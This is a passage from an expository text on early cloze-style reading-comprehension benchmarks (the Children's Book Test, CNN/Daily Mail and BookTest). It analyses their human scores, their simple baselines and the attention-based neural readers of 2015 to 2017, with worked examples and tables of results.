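A model can benefit from the passage without understanding it. When Hill and colleagues made the five-word model favor words that are frequent in the passage, it gained 4.9 points on names and 3.3 on nouns but lost 8.9 on prepositions. This makes sense, because a character who has just been mentioned several times will probably come up again, while the number of times "on" has occurred doesn't help fill the next gap.

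No program was best on all four classes of missing word. The last one in the table beat every other on names by more than 17 points but was almost 13 points behind the LSTM on verbs. An average would have hidden this, so reporting the classes separately was a good decision.

The scores also depend on which books are in the test. Given only the query, the LSTM got 50.0% of the names right on the five validation books and 40.8% on the five test books. The gap was 7.2 points for nouns and less than two for verbs and prepositions. Two programs can still be compared fairly on the same books, but a score on names could easily have been several points higher or lower with five different test books.

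### Why later work kept only names and nouns

Most researchers soon stopped using the verb and preposition questions. Kadlec, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *Text Understanding with the Attention Sum Reader Network*, leave them out because ordinary language models had already reached human level on them. Ghaeini, Fern and colleagues (2018), in *Dependent Gated Reading for Cloze-Style Question Answering*, omit them for the same reason. *Attention-over-Attention Neural Networks for Reading Comprehension* (2016) leaves them out because their answers depend less on the passage, and people can fill in prepositions without it.

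The second reason is stronger. A program may reach human level either by reading carefully or by knowing which words go together, so the score alone is no reason to drop a question. But the LSTM got 81.3% on verbs without seeing the passage, which leaves very little room for a better reader to score higher, even though the passage does help people.

Dropping the preposition questions did no harm, but dropping the verb questions also removed some that do require the story, because nobody had separated them from the ones like "said the king". Separating them takes human readers. *The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) used human readers to filter a different collection of passages from novels, keeping only those where people could guess the last word from the whole passage but not from its last sentence. Each passage kept cost $1.24, which is affordable for a test of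 ten thousand questions but expensive for a training set of several hundred thousand.

Removing the two classes leaves 229,488 training questions, about a third of the original number.

### Comprehension or story completion?

Even the remaining questions have a problem that news questions mostly avoid. Onishi, Wang and colleagues (2016) argue in *Who did What* that the Children's Book Test "tests story completion rather than reading comprehension". A story often leaves open what will happen next and sometimes surprises the reader.

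In the story of the borrowed bicycle, the query "_____ lost a borrowed bicycle at the lake" has one right answer, and a careful reader can find it. If the query is instead the next sentence of the story, "_____ bought a new one the following week," either name could fit. Omar may be replacing the bicycle he lost, or Dana may have given up waiting for him. The passage makes Omar somewhat more likely, but a reader who picks Dana has not misunderstood the passage.

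Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *NewsQA*, think comprehension is probably necessary for predicting the missing word, but that it may not be sufficient and other mechanisms may matter more. The claim that it is necessary seems too strong for missing verbs, since a program got almost three-quarters of them right by looking at two words on each side of the blank.

There is some evidence that people can seldom guess the exact next word of a story from what came before. Paperno and colleagues showed people passages of about 75 words from unpublished novels, with the last word missing. The first reader failed to guess it in 84–86% of cases. This figure overstates how hard the missing words in the Children's Book Test are to guess, because readers had no list of candidates and the researchers had already removed passages whose last word language models predicted easily.

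Onishi and colleagues suggest that surprises may explain why people score lower on the Children's Book Test (82%) than on the benchmark Onishi's team built (84%). The comparison is too weak to support this explanation. The 84% comes from 100 questions, so its standard error is almost 4 points. Their questions also have three or four choices on average instead of ten, so random guessing would get 32% on theirs and 10% on the storybook questions.

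The objection is also weaker for names than it first appears, because the test-taker sees the rest of the new sentence and only has to restore one word. In Esther's case, the query already includes the new development, that she thinks somebody exaggerated, and the reader can work out who from the passage. The objection applies more to questions about nouns, because the missing noun may itself be the new development. The list of candidates reduces this problem, since a noun that has already occurred in the story is less likely to be a surprise.

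Hill and colleagues presented their benchmark as a test of language models, and predicting what comes next is the right task for that. Other researchers then used it alongside the news questions to test text comprehension. Kadlec and colleagues were among them, but they noted that a summary suits this purpose particularly well because it often condenses the text.

### BookTest and the human score

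Paperno and colleagues also complain that nobody checked whether people could answer the individual questions. They note that people failed about a fifth of them even with the passage, and that many of the rest were answerable from the query alone. They conclude that only a small portion of the questions test whether a program understands the wider story. The "fifth" comes from the human score of 81.6%, which a later study gives reason to doubt.

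Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2016), in *Embracing data abundance*, built BookTest to see how well a program could do with more training questions. They made the questions the same way as the name and noun questions in the Children's Book Test, using 10,507 books for names and 3,555 for nouns. BookTest has 14,140,825 training questions, more than 60 times as many as the Children's Book Test has for those two word types. They removed every edition of the books in the original validation and test sets, so a program trained on BookTest could be tested fairly on the Children's Book Test.

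The program was the Attention Sum Reader, which the same laboratory at IBM had developed. The table gives its scores on the original test questions. An ensemble combines the predictions of several copies of the program.

| Training questions | Names, one copy | Names, ensemble | Nouns, one copy | Nouns, ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Children's Book Test | 68.6 | 71.0 | 63.4 | 68.9 |
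| BookTest | 76.2 | 78.4 | 80.8 | 83.7 |
| People, with passage | 81.6 | 81.6 | 81.6 | 81.6 |

Training on more data raised accuracy by 7.4 points on names and 14.8 on nouns over the best earlier ensembles. In the same year, several groups tried to improve the model's design while keeping the original training questions, and the best of them gained 1.0 point on names and 2.1 on nouns. The extra data lengthened training on one graphics processor from about two hours to about two weeks.

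It isn't clear what the program learned from the extra books. Its scores rose twice as much on nouns as on names, which fits the idea that it mainly learned more about which words go together, because a noun means the same thing in every book and a character's name usually does not. But a program that had become better at using the passage might also improve more on nouns. When Bajgar and colleagues trained on a sample of BookTest only as large as the original training set, scores on the Children's Book Test fell by about ten points. Questions made by the same procedure from other books thus prepared the program much less well than questions from similar books.

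The ensemble scored 83.7% on nouns, higher than the human score. Bajgar and colleagues then tested whether people could answer questions that the ensemble had got wrong. They divided 50 name questions and 50 noun questions from the validation set among ten colleagues, none of them native English speakers. The ten had unlimited time and knew that a machine had failed on these questions. They answered 66% of the name questions and 82% of the noun questions correctly.

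That second number is remarkable. People who were not native speakers did as well on the nouns that had defeated a strong program as Hill's native speakers had done on ordinary ones. The human score over all questions must therefore be higher than 81.6%, unless people do worse on the questions that the program finds easy. The ensemble got 82.3% of the validation names and 85.7% of the validation nouns right. If careful people got 95% of those same questions right, their overall scores would be:

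- names: 0.823 × 95% + 0.177 × 66% ≈ 90%
- nouns: 0.857 × 95% + 0.143 × 82% ≈ 93%

The 95% is an assumption, since nobody gave these people the questions that the program had answered correctly. For the overall score to drop to 81.6%, the assumed figure would have to be about 85% for names and just under 82% for nouns. The samples of 50 are also small, with margins of error of about 13 points for names and 11 for nouns. Bajgar and colleagues say that the original human scores might be too low, and that there may also be questions that a machine can answer and people cannot.

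Most likely, the 15 volunteers in 2015 didn't try as hard as the ten researchers, who were determined to beat a machine. In that case, 81.6% is what people score with ordinary care, and a program can pass it without reaching the limit of what a good reader can do. The passage probably also helps people more than the first experiment showed.

The same study limits how much the unpredictability of stories can matter. Bajgar and colleagues calculate that the ensemble and their human readers together would answer more than 92% of the name questions and 96% of the noun questions, if either's correct answer counts. Some of those answers must be lucky guesses, but with the rest of the sentence visible and ten words to choose from, few of the questions can be as open as the one about who bought the new bicycle.

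## Where do the candidate answers come from, and how far does guessing get?

In both benchmarks a program picks its answer from a list, so its score depends partly on what else is on the list.

### The two lists

In the news benchmark, the candidates are all the named entities in the article. CNN training articles have 26.4 on average and at most 527, while test articles have 24.5 on average and at most 396.

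Many of these candidates are implausible. Hermann and colleagues reproduce an article about a sailor who died in a parachute accident. It opens with "by ent423, ent261 correspondent", so the candidates include the journalist, ent423, and ent261, which is evidently CNN. Neither is a likely answer to a question about the sailor.

If the names were visible, a reader could often rule out nearly the whole list. Kadlec and colleagues show a CNN question about a fatal crash on a Florida racetrack:

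> Officials say the driver, 24-year-old Tavon Watson, lost control of a _____

The candidates include Tavon Watson, Walt Disney World Speedway, Highway Patrol, Lamborghini and Florida. Only the Lamborghini is something a driver can lose control of, so a program could guess it without reading the article. Once codes replace the names, the program has to use the article to identify which code is the car.

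In the Children's Book Test, the software picks the nine other candidates at random from words of the same type in the text. The published examples list all ten words alphabetically, so the order doesn't reveal the answer. When the text has too few words of the right type, the software adds other words, as in the question about Mr. Cropper. Hill and colleagues leave the exact rule to the notes that accompany the dataset.

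Fillers make some questions much easier than they look. Watarai and Tsuchiya (2020), in *Developing Dataset of Japanese Slot Filling Quizzes*, found one whose query is "Old Mr. _____ was nowhere to be seen". The candidates are Peter, Toad, back, first, minutes, peek, people, right, sort and word. A random guess has a 10% chance of being right, but anyone who knows what "Mr." means can narrow the choice to Peter and Toad, which raises the chance to 50%. Watarai and Tsuchiya's Japanese test, made from children's books, avoids this problem because every candidate is a character in the story.

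### The answer is always in the text

The software that makes the news questions discards any query whose answer does not occur in the article. The storybook software also ensures that the answer occurs in the passage. According to Bajgar and colleagues, it removes from the 21st sentence a name or noun that has already occurred in the previous twenty.

Because of this guarantee, a program only has to select an answer, not produce one as in Taylor's tests. The CNN questions and articles contain 118,497 different words, but the program has to consider only about 26 of them for each question. It also never has to notice that a passage doesn't answer the question, as a careful reader of real documents often must.

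Because the answer is guaranteed to appear in the passage, Kadlec and colleagues designed their program to choose only from the words there. They call this "a double-edged sword", since the program cannot give an answer that the passage does not contain. Hermann and colleagues had their neural networks choose from the whole vocabulary, so the networks had to learn that the answer is always a code. Chen and colleagues thought this unnecessary and let their network choose only among the entities in the article.

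Selecting an answer from the names in an article also helps much cruder methods, because any rule that ranks those names will sometimes rank the right one first.

### Four ways to answer without understanding

Here is a small invented article with a highlight made into a query:

> Wood lent Reyes a bicycle. A thief took it from Reyes in Milton. Officer Pell carried the bicycle to Reyes from Harrow. Wood is delighted.
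>
> Officer _____ returns bicycle to Reyes

The candidates are Harrow, Milton, Pell, Reyes and Wood, and the answer is Pell. The example shows names instead of codes to make it easier to read, but none of the four methods below uses any information that codes would hide.

*Random choice* has a 1 in 5 chance of picking Pell, or 20%.

*Maximum frequency* picks the candidate that occurs most often in the article. Reyes occurs three times, Wood twice, and the others once each, so it picks Reyes, which is wrong.

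*Exclusive frequency* does the same but skips any candidate in the query, because a short sentence rarely names the same thing twice. This rules out Reyes, so the method picks Wood, which is also wrong.

*Word distance* is the method, mentioned above for the storybooks, that lays the query over the text with the blank on a mention of a candidate. Suppose the blank is the *k*th word of the query and the mention is the *t*th word of the article. The *i*th query word, qᵢ, then falls on position t + i − k. Its penalty is the distance from there to the nearest copy of qᵢ in the article, up to a maximum of m:

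penalty(i) = min( |(t + i − k) − j|, m ), where j is the position of the nearest copy of qᵢ

A query word that does not occur in the article gets the full penalty m. The program adds up the penalties, repeats this for every mention of every candidate, and picks the candidate with the lowest total. Hermann and colleagues chose m = 8 because it worked best on the validation questions. Hill and colleagues chose m = 5 for the storybooks in the same way, and counted only matching words within the stretch of text that the query covers.

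In the example, the blank is the second word of the query. If it falls on Pell, the 15th word of the article, then "officer" falls on position 14, exactly where the article has "officer", so its penalty is 0. "Returns" is not in the article and costs 8. "Bicycle" falls on position 17 and the nearest copy is at 18, so it costs 1, and "to" and "Reyes" are also one place out. The table gives the best total for each candidate, with m = 8:

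| Candidate | officer | returns | bicycle | to | Reyes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pell | 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Milton | 2 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 19 |
| Reyes (third mention) | 5 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 25 |
| Wood (first mention) | 8 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 28 |
| Harrow | 7 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 33 |

Word distance picks Pell, which is right. But it would fail if the journalist had put the same fact another way:

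> Bicycle returned to Reyes by _____

The blank now comes after the other words, so the best-scoring candidate is one that comes just after "bicycle to Reyes" in the article. Harrow ranks first with a total of 17, Wood is second with 18, and Pell is last with 30. A reader who understood the article would know that a lake or a village could not have returned the bicycle.

### How well the four methods do

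The table shows the percentage of test questions each method gets right. Hermann and colleagues ran the methods on the news questions. Hill and colleagues ran them on the storybooks but did not report exclusive frequency. The random-choice figures for news are estimates based on the average length of the candidate lists.

| Method | CNN | *Daily Mail* | Storybook names | Storybook nouns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
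| Random choice | about 4 | about 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Maximum frequency | 33.2 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 28.1 |
| Exclusive frequency | 39.3 | 32.8 | – | – |
| Word distance | 50.9 | 55.5 | 39.8 | 36.4 |

Random guessing on the news questions is right a little more than 4% of the time, because short candidate lists raise the average chance more than long lists lower it. For example, two articles with 10 and 42 candidates have 26 on average, but the average chance of guessing right is (1/10 + 1/42) / 2, or 6.2%, rather than 1/26, or 3.8%.

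Counting names works because an article repeats the names of the people it is about, and the highlights are usually about the same people. Hermann and colleagues also measured how often the answer is among the few most frequent entities in the article. The figures are percentages and match their validation scores:

| Website | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
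| CNN | 30.5 | 47.7 | 58.1 | 70.6 | 85.1 |
| *Daily Mail* | 25.6 | 42.4 | 53.7 | 68.1 | 85.5 |

About 85% of the questions effectively have only ten candidate answers, even when the list is long. Very long lists matter less than they seem to because the article mentions most of the extra entities only once, in passing.

Excluding names that are already in the query adds 6 or 7 points to the frequency method. Hill and colleagues applied the same rule on CNN to a group of trained models that voted on the answer, and the score rose by only one point, from 68.4% to 69.4%. The models had presumably learned most of this rule from the training questions.

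The storybook scores for maximum frequency are harder to interpret because of the fillers. If a list has three names and seven nouns, someone who knows only that the answer is a name will guess correctly a third of the time, which is about the same as the maximum-frequency score.

A badly chosen baseline can make a test look harder than it is. Hill and colleagues also ran the sliding window from MCTest on the CNN questions, and it scored 0.6%, far worse than random choice. This is probably largely because the method gives extra weight to rare words. A name that occurs once adds 0.69 to a window's score, while one that occurs six times adds 0.15, and the answer is usually one of the most common names. The method did far better on MCTest, where the candidates are phrases rather than names from the story.

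### Why matching words beat parsing sentences

Hermann and colleagues also tried a method that uses much more knowledge of language. *Frame-semantic parsing* is software analysis that works out who did what to whom. Their program used it to turn the query and the article into triples, each made of a verb and the two things it connects, and then tried a series of rules in order:

1. Find the same verb with the same partner: for "X loves Suse", look for "Kim loves Suse".
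2. Do the same for statements with "is", such as "X is president".
3. Accept a different partner: "X won Oscar" matches "Tom won Academy Award".
4. Accept the reverse order: "X met Suse" matches "Suse met Tom".
5. Accept a different verb: "X likes candy" matches "Tom loves candy".
6. If nothing matches, use exclusive frequency.

When a rule gives several answers, the program picks one of them at random. In the bicycle article, no one "returns" anything, so the program would reach the fifth rule. Wood lent a bicycle and Pell carried one, so it would choose between them at random.

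The parser worked on the original text, with the names visible, and scored 40.2% on CNN and 35.5% on the *Daily Mail*. Word distance scored 10.7 and 20.0 points higher. On CNN the parser was only slightly better than its last rule, which scores 39.3% alone, and on the validation questions it was slightly worse (36.3% against 36.6%). Either the other five rules seldom applied, or they were wrong about as often as the guesses they replaced.

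Hermann and colleagues had expected the parser to win. They give two reasons why it did not. It missed many relations, especially in the clipped language of highlights, and it could not easily combine information from several sentences. They illustrate the first with this query:

> Tom Hanks is friends with X's manager, Scooter Brown

The article says that "he is good friends with Scooter Brown, manager for Carly Rae Jepson". A person sees at once that the answer is Jepson. The parser found neither the friendship nor the management in the query, perhaps because neither "is friends with" nor "X's manager" has an ordinary verb for the action. The word distance method doesn't need to identify these relations, because the query and the article's sentence share "is", "friends", "with", "manager" and Scooter Brown, all within a few words of Jepson's name.

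Hermann and colleagues report that word distance gets this one right, but the formula alone would get it wrong. If each name counts as one word, "he" counts as Tom Hanks, and punctuation is ignored, the total distance is 32 with the blank aligned to Jepson and only 14 with it aligned to Scooter Brown. Their program probably also skipped names already in the query, such as Brown, as exclusive frequency does.

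Overlap of this kind is especially common in the *Daily Mail*, whose highlights often reuse the article's wording, so word distance does better there than on CNN, although counting names does worse. Hermann and colleagues expected word distance to do much worse on ordinary questions, since a question like "Whose manager is friends with Tom Hanks?" is not structured like a sentence in the article.

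The parser's low score does not show that the news questions require a neural network. Chen and colleagues objected that the parser's coverage was too poor to represent what conventional methods could do. They trained a conventional classifier, a program that learns how much weight to give clues its makers have chosen. Using eight kinds of clue, including frequency and word distance, it scored 67.9% on CNN, more than any network Hermann and colleagues had built.

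### How to read a score

The Attentive Reader, one of Hermann and colleagues' neural networks, scored 63.0% on CNN, about 59 points above random choice but only 12 points above the word distance baseline. The 12-point difference is certainly real, because with 3,198 test questions the standard error of each score is less than one point. Still, any claim that the network understands what it reads has to rest on those 12 points or on evidence about which questions it gets right.

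The scores alone do not show which questions those are. The network may have got right every question that word distance did, plus another 12.1% of the questions. Or both may have been right on as few as 13.9% of the questions, with the network right on every question that word distance got wrong. To find out, one has to compare the answers question by question, or remove the questions that simple methods can solve, as the makers of some later tests did.

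The practical limit on accuracy is also below 100%. Chen and colleagues judged about a quarter of their CNN sample to be faulty, ambiguous or too hard for people. If the limit is about 75%, the word-distance method falls 24 points short of it, and the Attentive Reader closed half of that gap. The limit is rough, since the sample had only 100 questions and a program can guess some of the faulty ones correctly.

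Programs and baselines should also be tested on the same questions. Maximum frequency scores 30.5% on the CNN articles from March 2015 and 33.2% on those from April, and the parser's score rises by almost four points between the two months. A new program that gained three points only because it was tested on a different month would not be better at reading.

On the storybooks, word distance is too weak a baseline. A program that gets 55% of the missing nouns right beats it by almost 19 points, but the LSTM got 54.1% from the query alone.

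## How did the programs of 2015 to 2017 find the answers?

The word distance baseline answers 50.9% of the CNN questions correctly, and by 2017 the best single neural network answered 77.9%. Researchers built these now outdated networks for the benchmarks, often with only a few million adjustable values, whereas today's language models have billions and learn from much of the internet. In December 2016, *Building Large Machine Reading-Comprehension Datasets using Paragraph Vectors* described the news benchmark as "headed towards retirement" because programs and people scored so similarly on it. The old networks are still useful for judging the benchmarks because they are simple enough for people to follow how they reach an answer.

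### Attention

Like the embedding models, a reader first turns each word into a list of numbers, or *vector*, with perhaps a hundred or a few hundred entries. One recurrent network, such as the LSTM described earlier, then processes the article from left to right, and another processes it from right to left. Joining the two networks' outputs at the *i*th word gives a vector hᵢ that reflects both the word and its surroundings. The same process turns the query into a single vector q.

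The simplest network that Hermann and colleagues built, the Deep LSTM Reader, processed the query and then the whole article as one sequence and answered from its running record at the end, without keeping the separate vectors. That record has a fixed size, and at the end of a 700-word article it must still hold whatever the answer depends on. The network scored 57.0% on CNN.

*Attention* removes this bottleneck. The reader keeps every hᵢ, gives each one a score for its relevance to the query, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The usual way to do this is the softmax function:

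αᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ)

If three words have scores of 3, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The readers below differ mainly in how they calculate the scores and use the weights.

### Blending the passage into one vector

The Attentive Reader, also by Hermann and colleagues, works in three steps:

1. scoreᵢ = w · tanh(A hᵢ + B q)
2. r = Σᵢ αᵢ hᵢ
3. P(a) ∝ exp(eₐ · tanh(C r + D q))

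A, B, C and D are tables of adjustable values, w is a list of them, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Step 2 blends the whole article into one vector r, in which the words with large weights count the most. Step 3 combines r with the query and compares the result with a vector eₐ for each possible answer.

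A control version of the network that gave every word the same weight scored 39.4% on CNN, against 63.0% for the Attentive Reader. Without attention, the network did about as well as the exclusive frequency baseline (39.3%), which only counts names.

The Impatient Reader rereads the article after each word of the query and updates its blend each time. It scored 0.8 points higher than the Attentive Reader on CNN and 1.0 points lower on the *Daily Mail*. Kadlec and colleagues retrained their own reader with the same settings but different random starting values, and its accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 2.5 points, so there is little sign that rereading helped.

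Chen and colleagues simplified the Attentive Reader and gained 9.7 points on CNN and 7.0 on the *Daily Mail*:

1. scoreᵢ = q · W hᵢ
2. r = Σᵢ αᵢ hᵢ
3. answer = the entity a in the passage with the highest eₐ · r

The score is called *bilinear*. In a plain dot product, q · hᵢ, each number in the query's vector is multiplied only by the number in the same place in the word's vector. The table W has an adjustable value for every pair of places, so the network can learn that one feature of a query goes with a different feature of a passage. Chen and colleagues also dropped the layer that mixes the query back in at step 3 and considered only entities in the passage, but they thought that only the bilinear score mattered. Their network also started from word vectors that others had trained on a large amount of text, which the Attentive Reader did not, so the new formula may not account for all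 of the improvement.

### Adding up the mentions

Kadlec and colleagues saw a problem with blending. Suppose an article reports a UFO over a city in January and again in March, and the query asks when an observer spotted it. Both months are good answers, so a reader may give them equal weight. The blend then lies halfway between the two vectors, and the nearest word may be "February". (With one widely used set of word vectors, it is.)

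Their Attention Sum Reader avoids this by never blending. It uses the plain dot product as its score, and then adds up the weights on every mention of a candidate:

P(a) ∝ Σ αᵢ, over all positions i where a occurs

Take the article about Officer Pell and the query "Officer _____ returns bicycle to Reyes". Suppose that the reader gives these weights:

| Candidate | Weight on each mention | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
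| Reyes | 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Pell | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Wood, Milton and Harrow together | small | 0.20 |

The reader answers Reyes, although the mention with the highest weight is Pell's. The rule favours candidates that the article names often, as Kadlec and colleagues acknowledge. If the reader gave every mention the same weight regardless of the query, it would give the same answer as the maximum frequency baseline.

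Adding up the weights favors names that appear often, which helps on these benchmarks. The answer is the most frequent name in about 30% of the CNN articles. In the storybook questions about names, it is the most frequent candidate in 1,071 of 2,500 test questions, according to *Attention-over-Attention Neural Networks for Reading Comprehension*. Adding up the weights is also reasonable when an article describes the same event several times, since each description provides some evidence.

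The bias leads to errors when the answer is a minor figure. Kadlec and colleagues found that accuracy drops sharply as the answer becomes rarer relative to the other candidates. In one CNN question that their program got wrong, the right entity occurs three times in the article, once together with the word "film". Another entity occurs seven times, six of them together with "film", which Kadlec and colleagues think misled the program. On the storybooks, however, their program also did fairly well when the answer was among the rarest candidates.

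### How far five words go

The window memory network of Hill and colleagues, which compares the five words centred on the blank with the five centred on each mention of a candidate, has no recurrent network at all and ignores the rest of the query. Each of the five places has its own table of word vectors, so "producer" just before a name counts differently from "producer" just after it. The vector for a window is the sum of its five word vectors:

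c = E₁(x₁) + E₂(x₂) + E₃(x₃) + E₄(x₄) + E₅(x₅)

The network takes the dot product of each of a candidate's windows with the blank's window, applies softmax to the results, and adds up the weights for each candidate.

The Clarkson question shows which clues remain. Its query begins "producer X will not press charges against ent212", and the answer is ent193.

| Window | Two before | One before | Centre | One after | Two after |
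| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The blank | – | producer | X | will | not |
| Clarkson, first sentence | struck | by | ent212 | will | not |
| Tymon | subjected | producer | ent193 | " | to |

Clarkson's window shares two words with the blank's window and Tymon's shares only one, so counting matches gives the wrong answer. A trained network can learn that "producer" before a name is much stronger evidence than "will not" after it. The query already names Clarkson in "against ent212", which is a reason to rule him out, but the network cannot learn to use this because those words lie outside the window.

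Training such a network is awkward because the training data give the right name but not the mention that supports it. Hill and colleagues used a method they call *self-supervision*. Of the windows around the right answer, it treats the one that the network currently scores highest as the supporting mention, and it adjusts the network's parameters whenever a window around another candidate scores higher.

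With this method the network scored 66.8% on CNN, compared with 63.8% for the previous best, the Impatient Reader, which goes through the entire article once for each word of the query. Chen and colleagues took this result as a sign of local matching.

The window network's three-point lead over the Impatient Reader depended on self-supervision and on adding up each candidate's windows, which rewards names that occur often. It does not mean that short windows are better than whole articles. The network scored 60.6% without self-supervision, and 62.0% with self-supervision but without adding up the windows. Both scores are below the Impatient Reader's. Hill and colleagues also credit the training method. They suspect that recurrent readers naturally concentrate on small stretches of text, in which case the two designs use much the same information.

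A later experiment gives stronger evidence for the point about local matching. In *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*, Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016) built BiDAF, a reader in which the passage's words attend to the query's words and vice versa. To speed up training on the news questions, they cut each article into 19-word windows, one around each entity mention, and their recurrent networks carried nothing from one window to the next. Like the Attention Sum Reader, BiDAF added up the results for each candidate. It scored 76.9% on CNN and 79.6% on the *Daily Mail*, better than any earlier single reader.

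Nineteen words are about the length of a sentence, which leaves room for a good deal of paraphrase, so BiDAF may have done more than match identical words. But the result shows that a program could do about as well as any had on this benchmark without connecting one part of an article to another, except by adding up scores.

### Several passes, and the scores

Dhingra, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Gated-Attention Readers for Text Comprehension*, combined attention with several passes over the text. In each pass, every passage word first gets its own summary of the query, q̃ᵢ, weighted towards the query words that are most relevant to it. The reader then multiplies the two vectors entry by entry:

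xᵢ = hᵢ ⊙ q̃ᵢ

When an entry in the query's summary is near zero, multiplying brings the same entry in the word's vector close to zero, so the query filters what the next pass receives. After three passes, the reader adds up attention weights as the Attention Sum Reader does. On Who did What, another cloze benchmark made from news, multiplying the two vectors gave 68.0% accuracy, while adding them gave 64.5%. A fourth pass improved on the third by only 0.2 points.

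The table gives the percentage of test questions that a single trained copy of each reader answered correctly. A dash means the reader's makers reported no score.

| Method | Year | CNN | *Daily Mail* | Storybook names | Storybook nouns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word distance baseline | 2015 | 50.9 | 55.5 | 39.8 | 36.4 |
| Deep LSTM Reader | 2015 | 57.0 | 62.2 | – | – |
| Attentive Reader | 2015 | 63.0 | 69.0 | – | – |
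| Impatient Reader | 2015 | 63.8 | 68.0 | – | – |
| Window memory network | 2015 | 66.8 | – | 66.6 | 63.0 |
| Attention Sum Reader | 2016 | 69.5 | 73.9 | 68.6 | 63.4 |
| Bilinear reader | 2016 | 72.7 | 76.0 | – | – |
| Attention-over-Attention Reader | 2016 | 74.4 | – | 72.0 | 69.4 |
| BiDAF | 2016 | 76.9 | 79.6 | – | – |
| Gated-Attention Reader, first version | 2016 | 73.8 | 75.7 | 69.0 | 63.9 |
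| Gated-Attention Reader, revised | 2017 | 77.9 | 80.9 | 74.9 | 70.7 |
| People, with passage | 2015 | – | – | 81.6 | 81.6 |

The last Gated-Attention row takes the best of four variants on each benchmark. Differences of a point or two between neighbouring rows mean little, because a program's score varies from one training run to the next. The overall rise is real, but much of it came from details. For instance, the revised Gated-Attention Reader differs from the first version partly because it starts from word vectors trained on about six billion words of other text.

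Programs answered more storybook questions correctly when Dhingra and colleagues marked each passage word that also occurs in the query. The score rose from 71.4% to 74.9% on names and from 68.0% to 70.7% on nouns. On CNN, the score fell slightly, from 77.8% to 77.4%. The CNN program had over three times as many training questions, so it had presumably learned to detect shared words without the marks.

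The Attention-over-Attention Reader gives each query word its own set of weights and then weights the query words too. Its score rose from 72.0% to 74.0% on names and from 69.4% to 73.1% on nouns when it also tried each of its five best answers in the blank and used simple language models to rate how natural the sentence was. Word sequences counted in the passage itself helped most with names, while general knowledge of the language helped more with nouns.

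### What the readers stored about each name

Wang, Onishi and colleagues (2016) found in *Emergent Predication Structure in Hidden State Vectors of Neural Readers* that the readers that blend and the readers that add up mentions do nearly the same thing on the news questions, although their designs look different.

They propose that the vector hᵢ at an entity's code has two parts. One is a pointer, which records only which code it is. The other represents what the text says about the entity at that point. At the code for Tymon, for example, hᵢ would hold a pointer to ent193 and something like "producer whom somebody attacked". The query's vector would hold only a description, "producer who will not press charges", with the pointer left empty. The program would then answer by finding descriptions that fit the query and reading off their pointers.

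Nobody designed the readers this way, so Wang and colleagues tested whether training had produced the structure. They took a bilinear reader trained on CNN and calculated the match eₐ · hᵢ between each candidate's answer vector and every position in the test articles:

| Position | Average match |
| --- | --- |
| Where the candidate's code occurs | 10.70 |
| One word before or after it | 2.25 |
| Everywhere the code does not occur | −0.58 |

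The match is high at the code's position and drops within one word of it. The answer vectors are also almost unrelated to the query's vector (their average cosine is −0.03, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same direction). Both results fit the idea of a separate pointer.

It follows that blending amounts to adding up. The blended reader picks the candidate with the highest eₐ · r, and since r is a weighted sum,

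eₐ · r = Σᵢ αᵢ (eₐ · hᵢ) ≈ 10.7 × (weight on a's mentions) − 0.6 × (weight elsewhere)

With the weights from the bicycle example, Reyes gets 10.7 × 0.45 − 0.6 × 0.55, or about 4.5, and Pell gets 10.7 × 0.35 − 0.6 × 0.65, or about 3.4. The blended reader also answers Reyes, so it has the same bias towards frequent names. The "February" problem hardly arises here, because the vectors for different codes are nearly unrelated and none lies between two others.

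There is good evidence for the pointer, but much weaker evidence that the rest of the vector represents a *statement*. Wang and colleagues showed that the query's vector is more similar to the vectors at entity codes than to the answer vectors (a cosine of 0.22 against −0.03), but a vector that recorded only the neighbouring words could produce the same result.

They also measured how much the codes help. On Who did What, which leaves names visible, the bilinear reader scored 45.8%. After they replaced the names with codes and retrained it, it scored 64.5%. A simpler reader that kept the names but received a marker at every mention of a candidate scored 64.4%. The benefit seems to come mostly from knowing where each candidate occurs, which human readers have to work out for themselves.

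### Paraphrase or proximity?

One reading of all this is that the networks learned to match a query with a passage that says the same thing in other words. Hermann and colleagues give an example that the Attentive Reader got right:

> X bows out of the "ent321" sequel

The article reports that ent201, a film director, said "she won't be back for the sequel". The names closest to the word "sequel" in the article are ent100, the title of the sequel, and ent341, who wrote the books, so choosing the nearest name would not pick out the director. The reader has to connect "bows out" in the question with "won't be back", or at least with something else about her. Chen and colleagues found the same strength in matching paraphrases when they sorted 100 CNN questions by hand. Their network answered 39 of the 41 paraphrase questions correctly, and a conventional classifier answered 32.

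Dhingra and colleagues looked at how the weights change between passes. One Who did What question reports that President Obama will push for higher financial standards at a summit, and its blank is in the phrase "XXX said thursday". The article contains the very similar phrase "taro aso said friday", but the answer is Timothy Geithner, who announced Obama's plans. For Geithner's mention, the model put the weight on "financial regulatory standards" in the first pass and on "us president" in the next. Aso matched only one of these, and the model chose Geithner despite the more similar wording next to Aso's name.

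The networks may instead have found the answer by picking names that appeared often and close to the query's words, with some tolerance for synonyms. Five words around each name were enough to beat the 2015 programs, and 19 were enough to nearly reach the highest score on CNN. All the later designs in the table favor names that appear often. Hermann and colleagues noted that the Attentive Reader combines matching of meanings with "rough heuristic indicators" such as how close the query's words are to a candidate.

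The examples of paraphrase are also weaker evidence than the scores. Hermann and colleagues chose theirs partly because the articles were short, and a picture of attention weights shows which words influenced an answer but not why. They also reproduce the fashion question "X dedicated their fall fashion show to moms". Its article has "fall", "fashion show" and "dedicating" close to the right name, so a reader could answer correctly without linking "mamma" to "moms".

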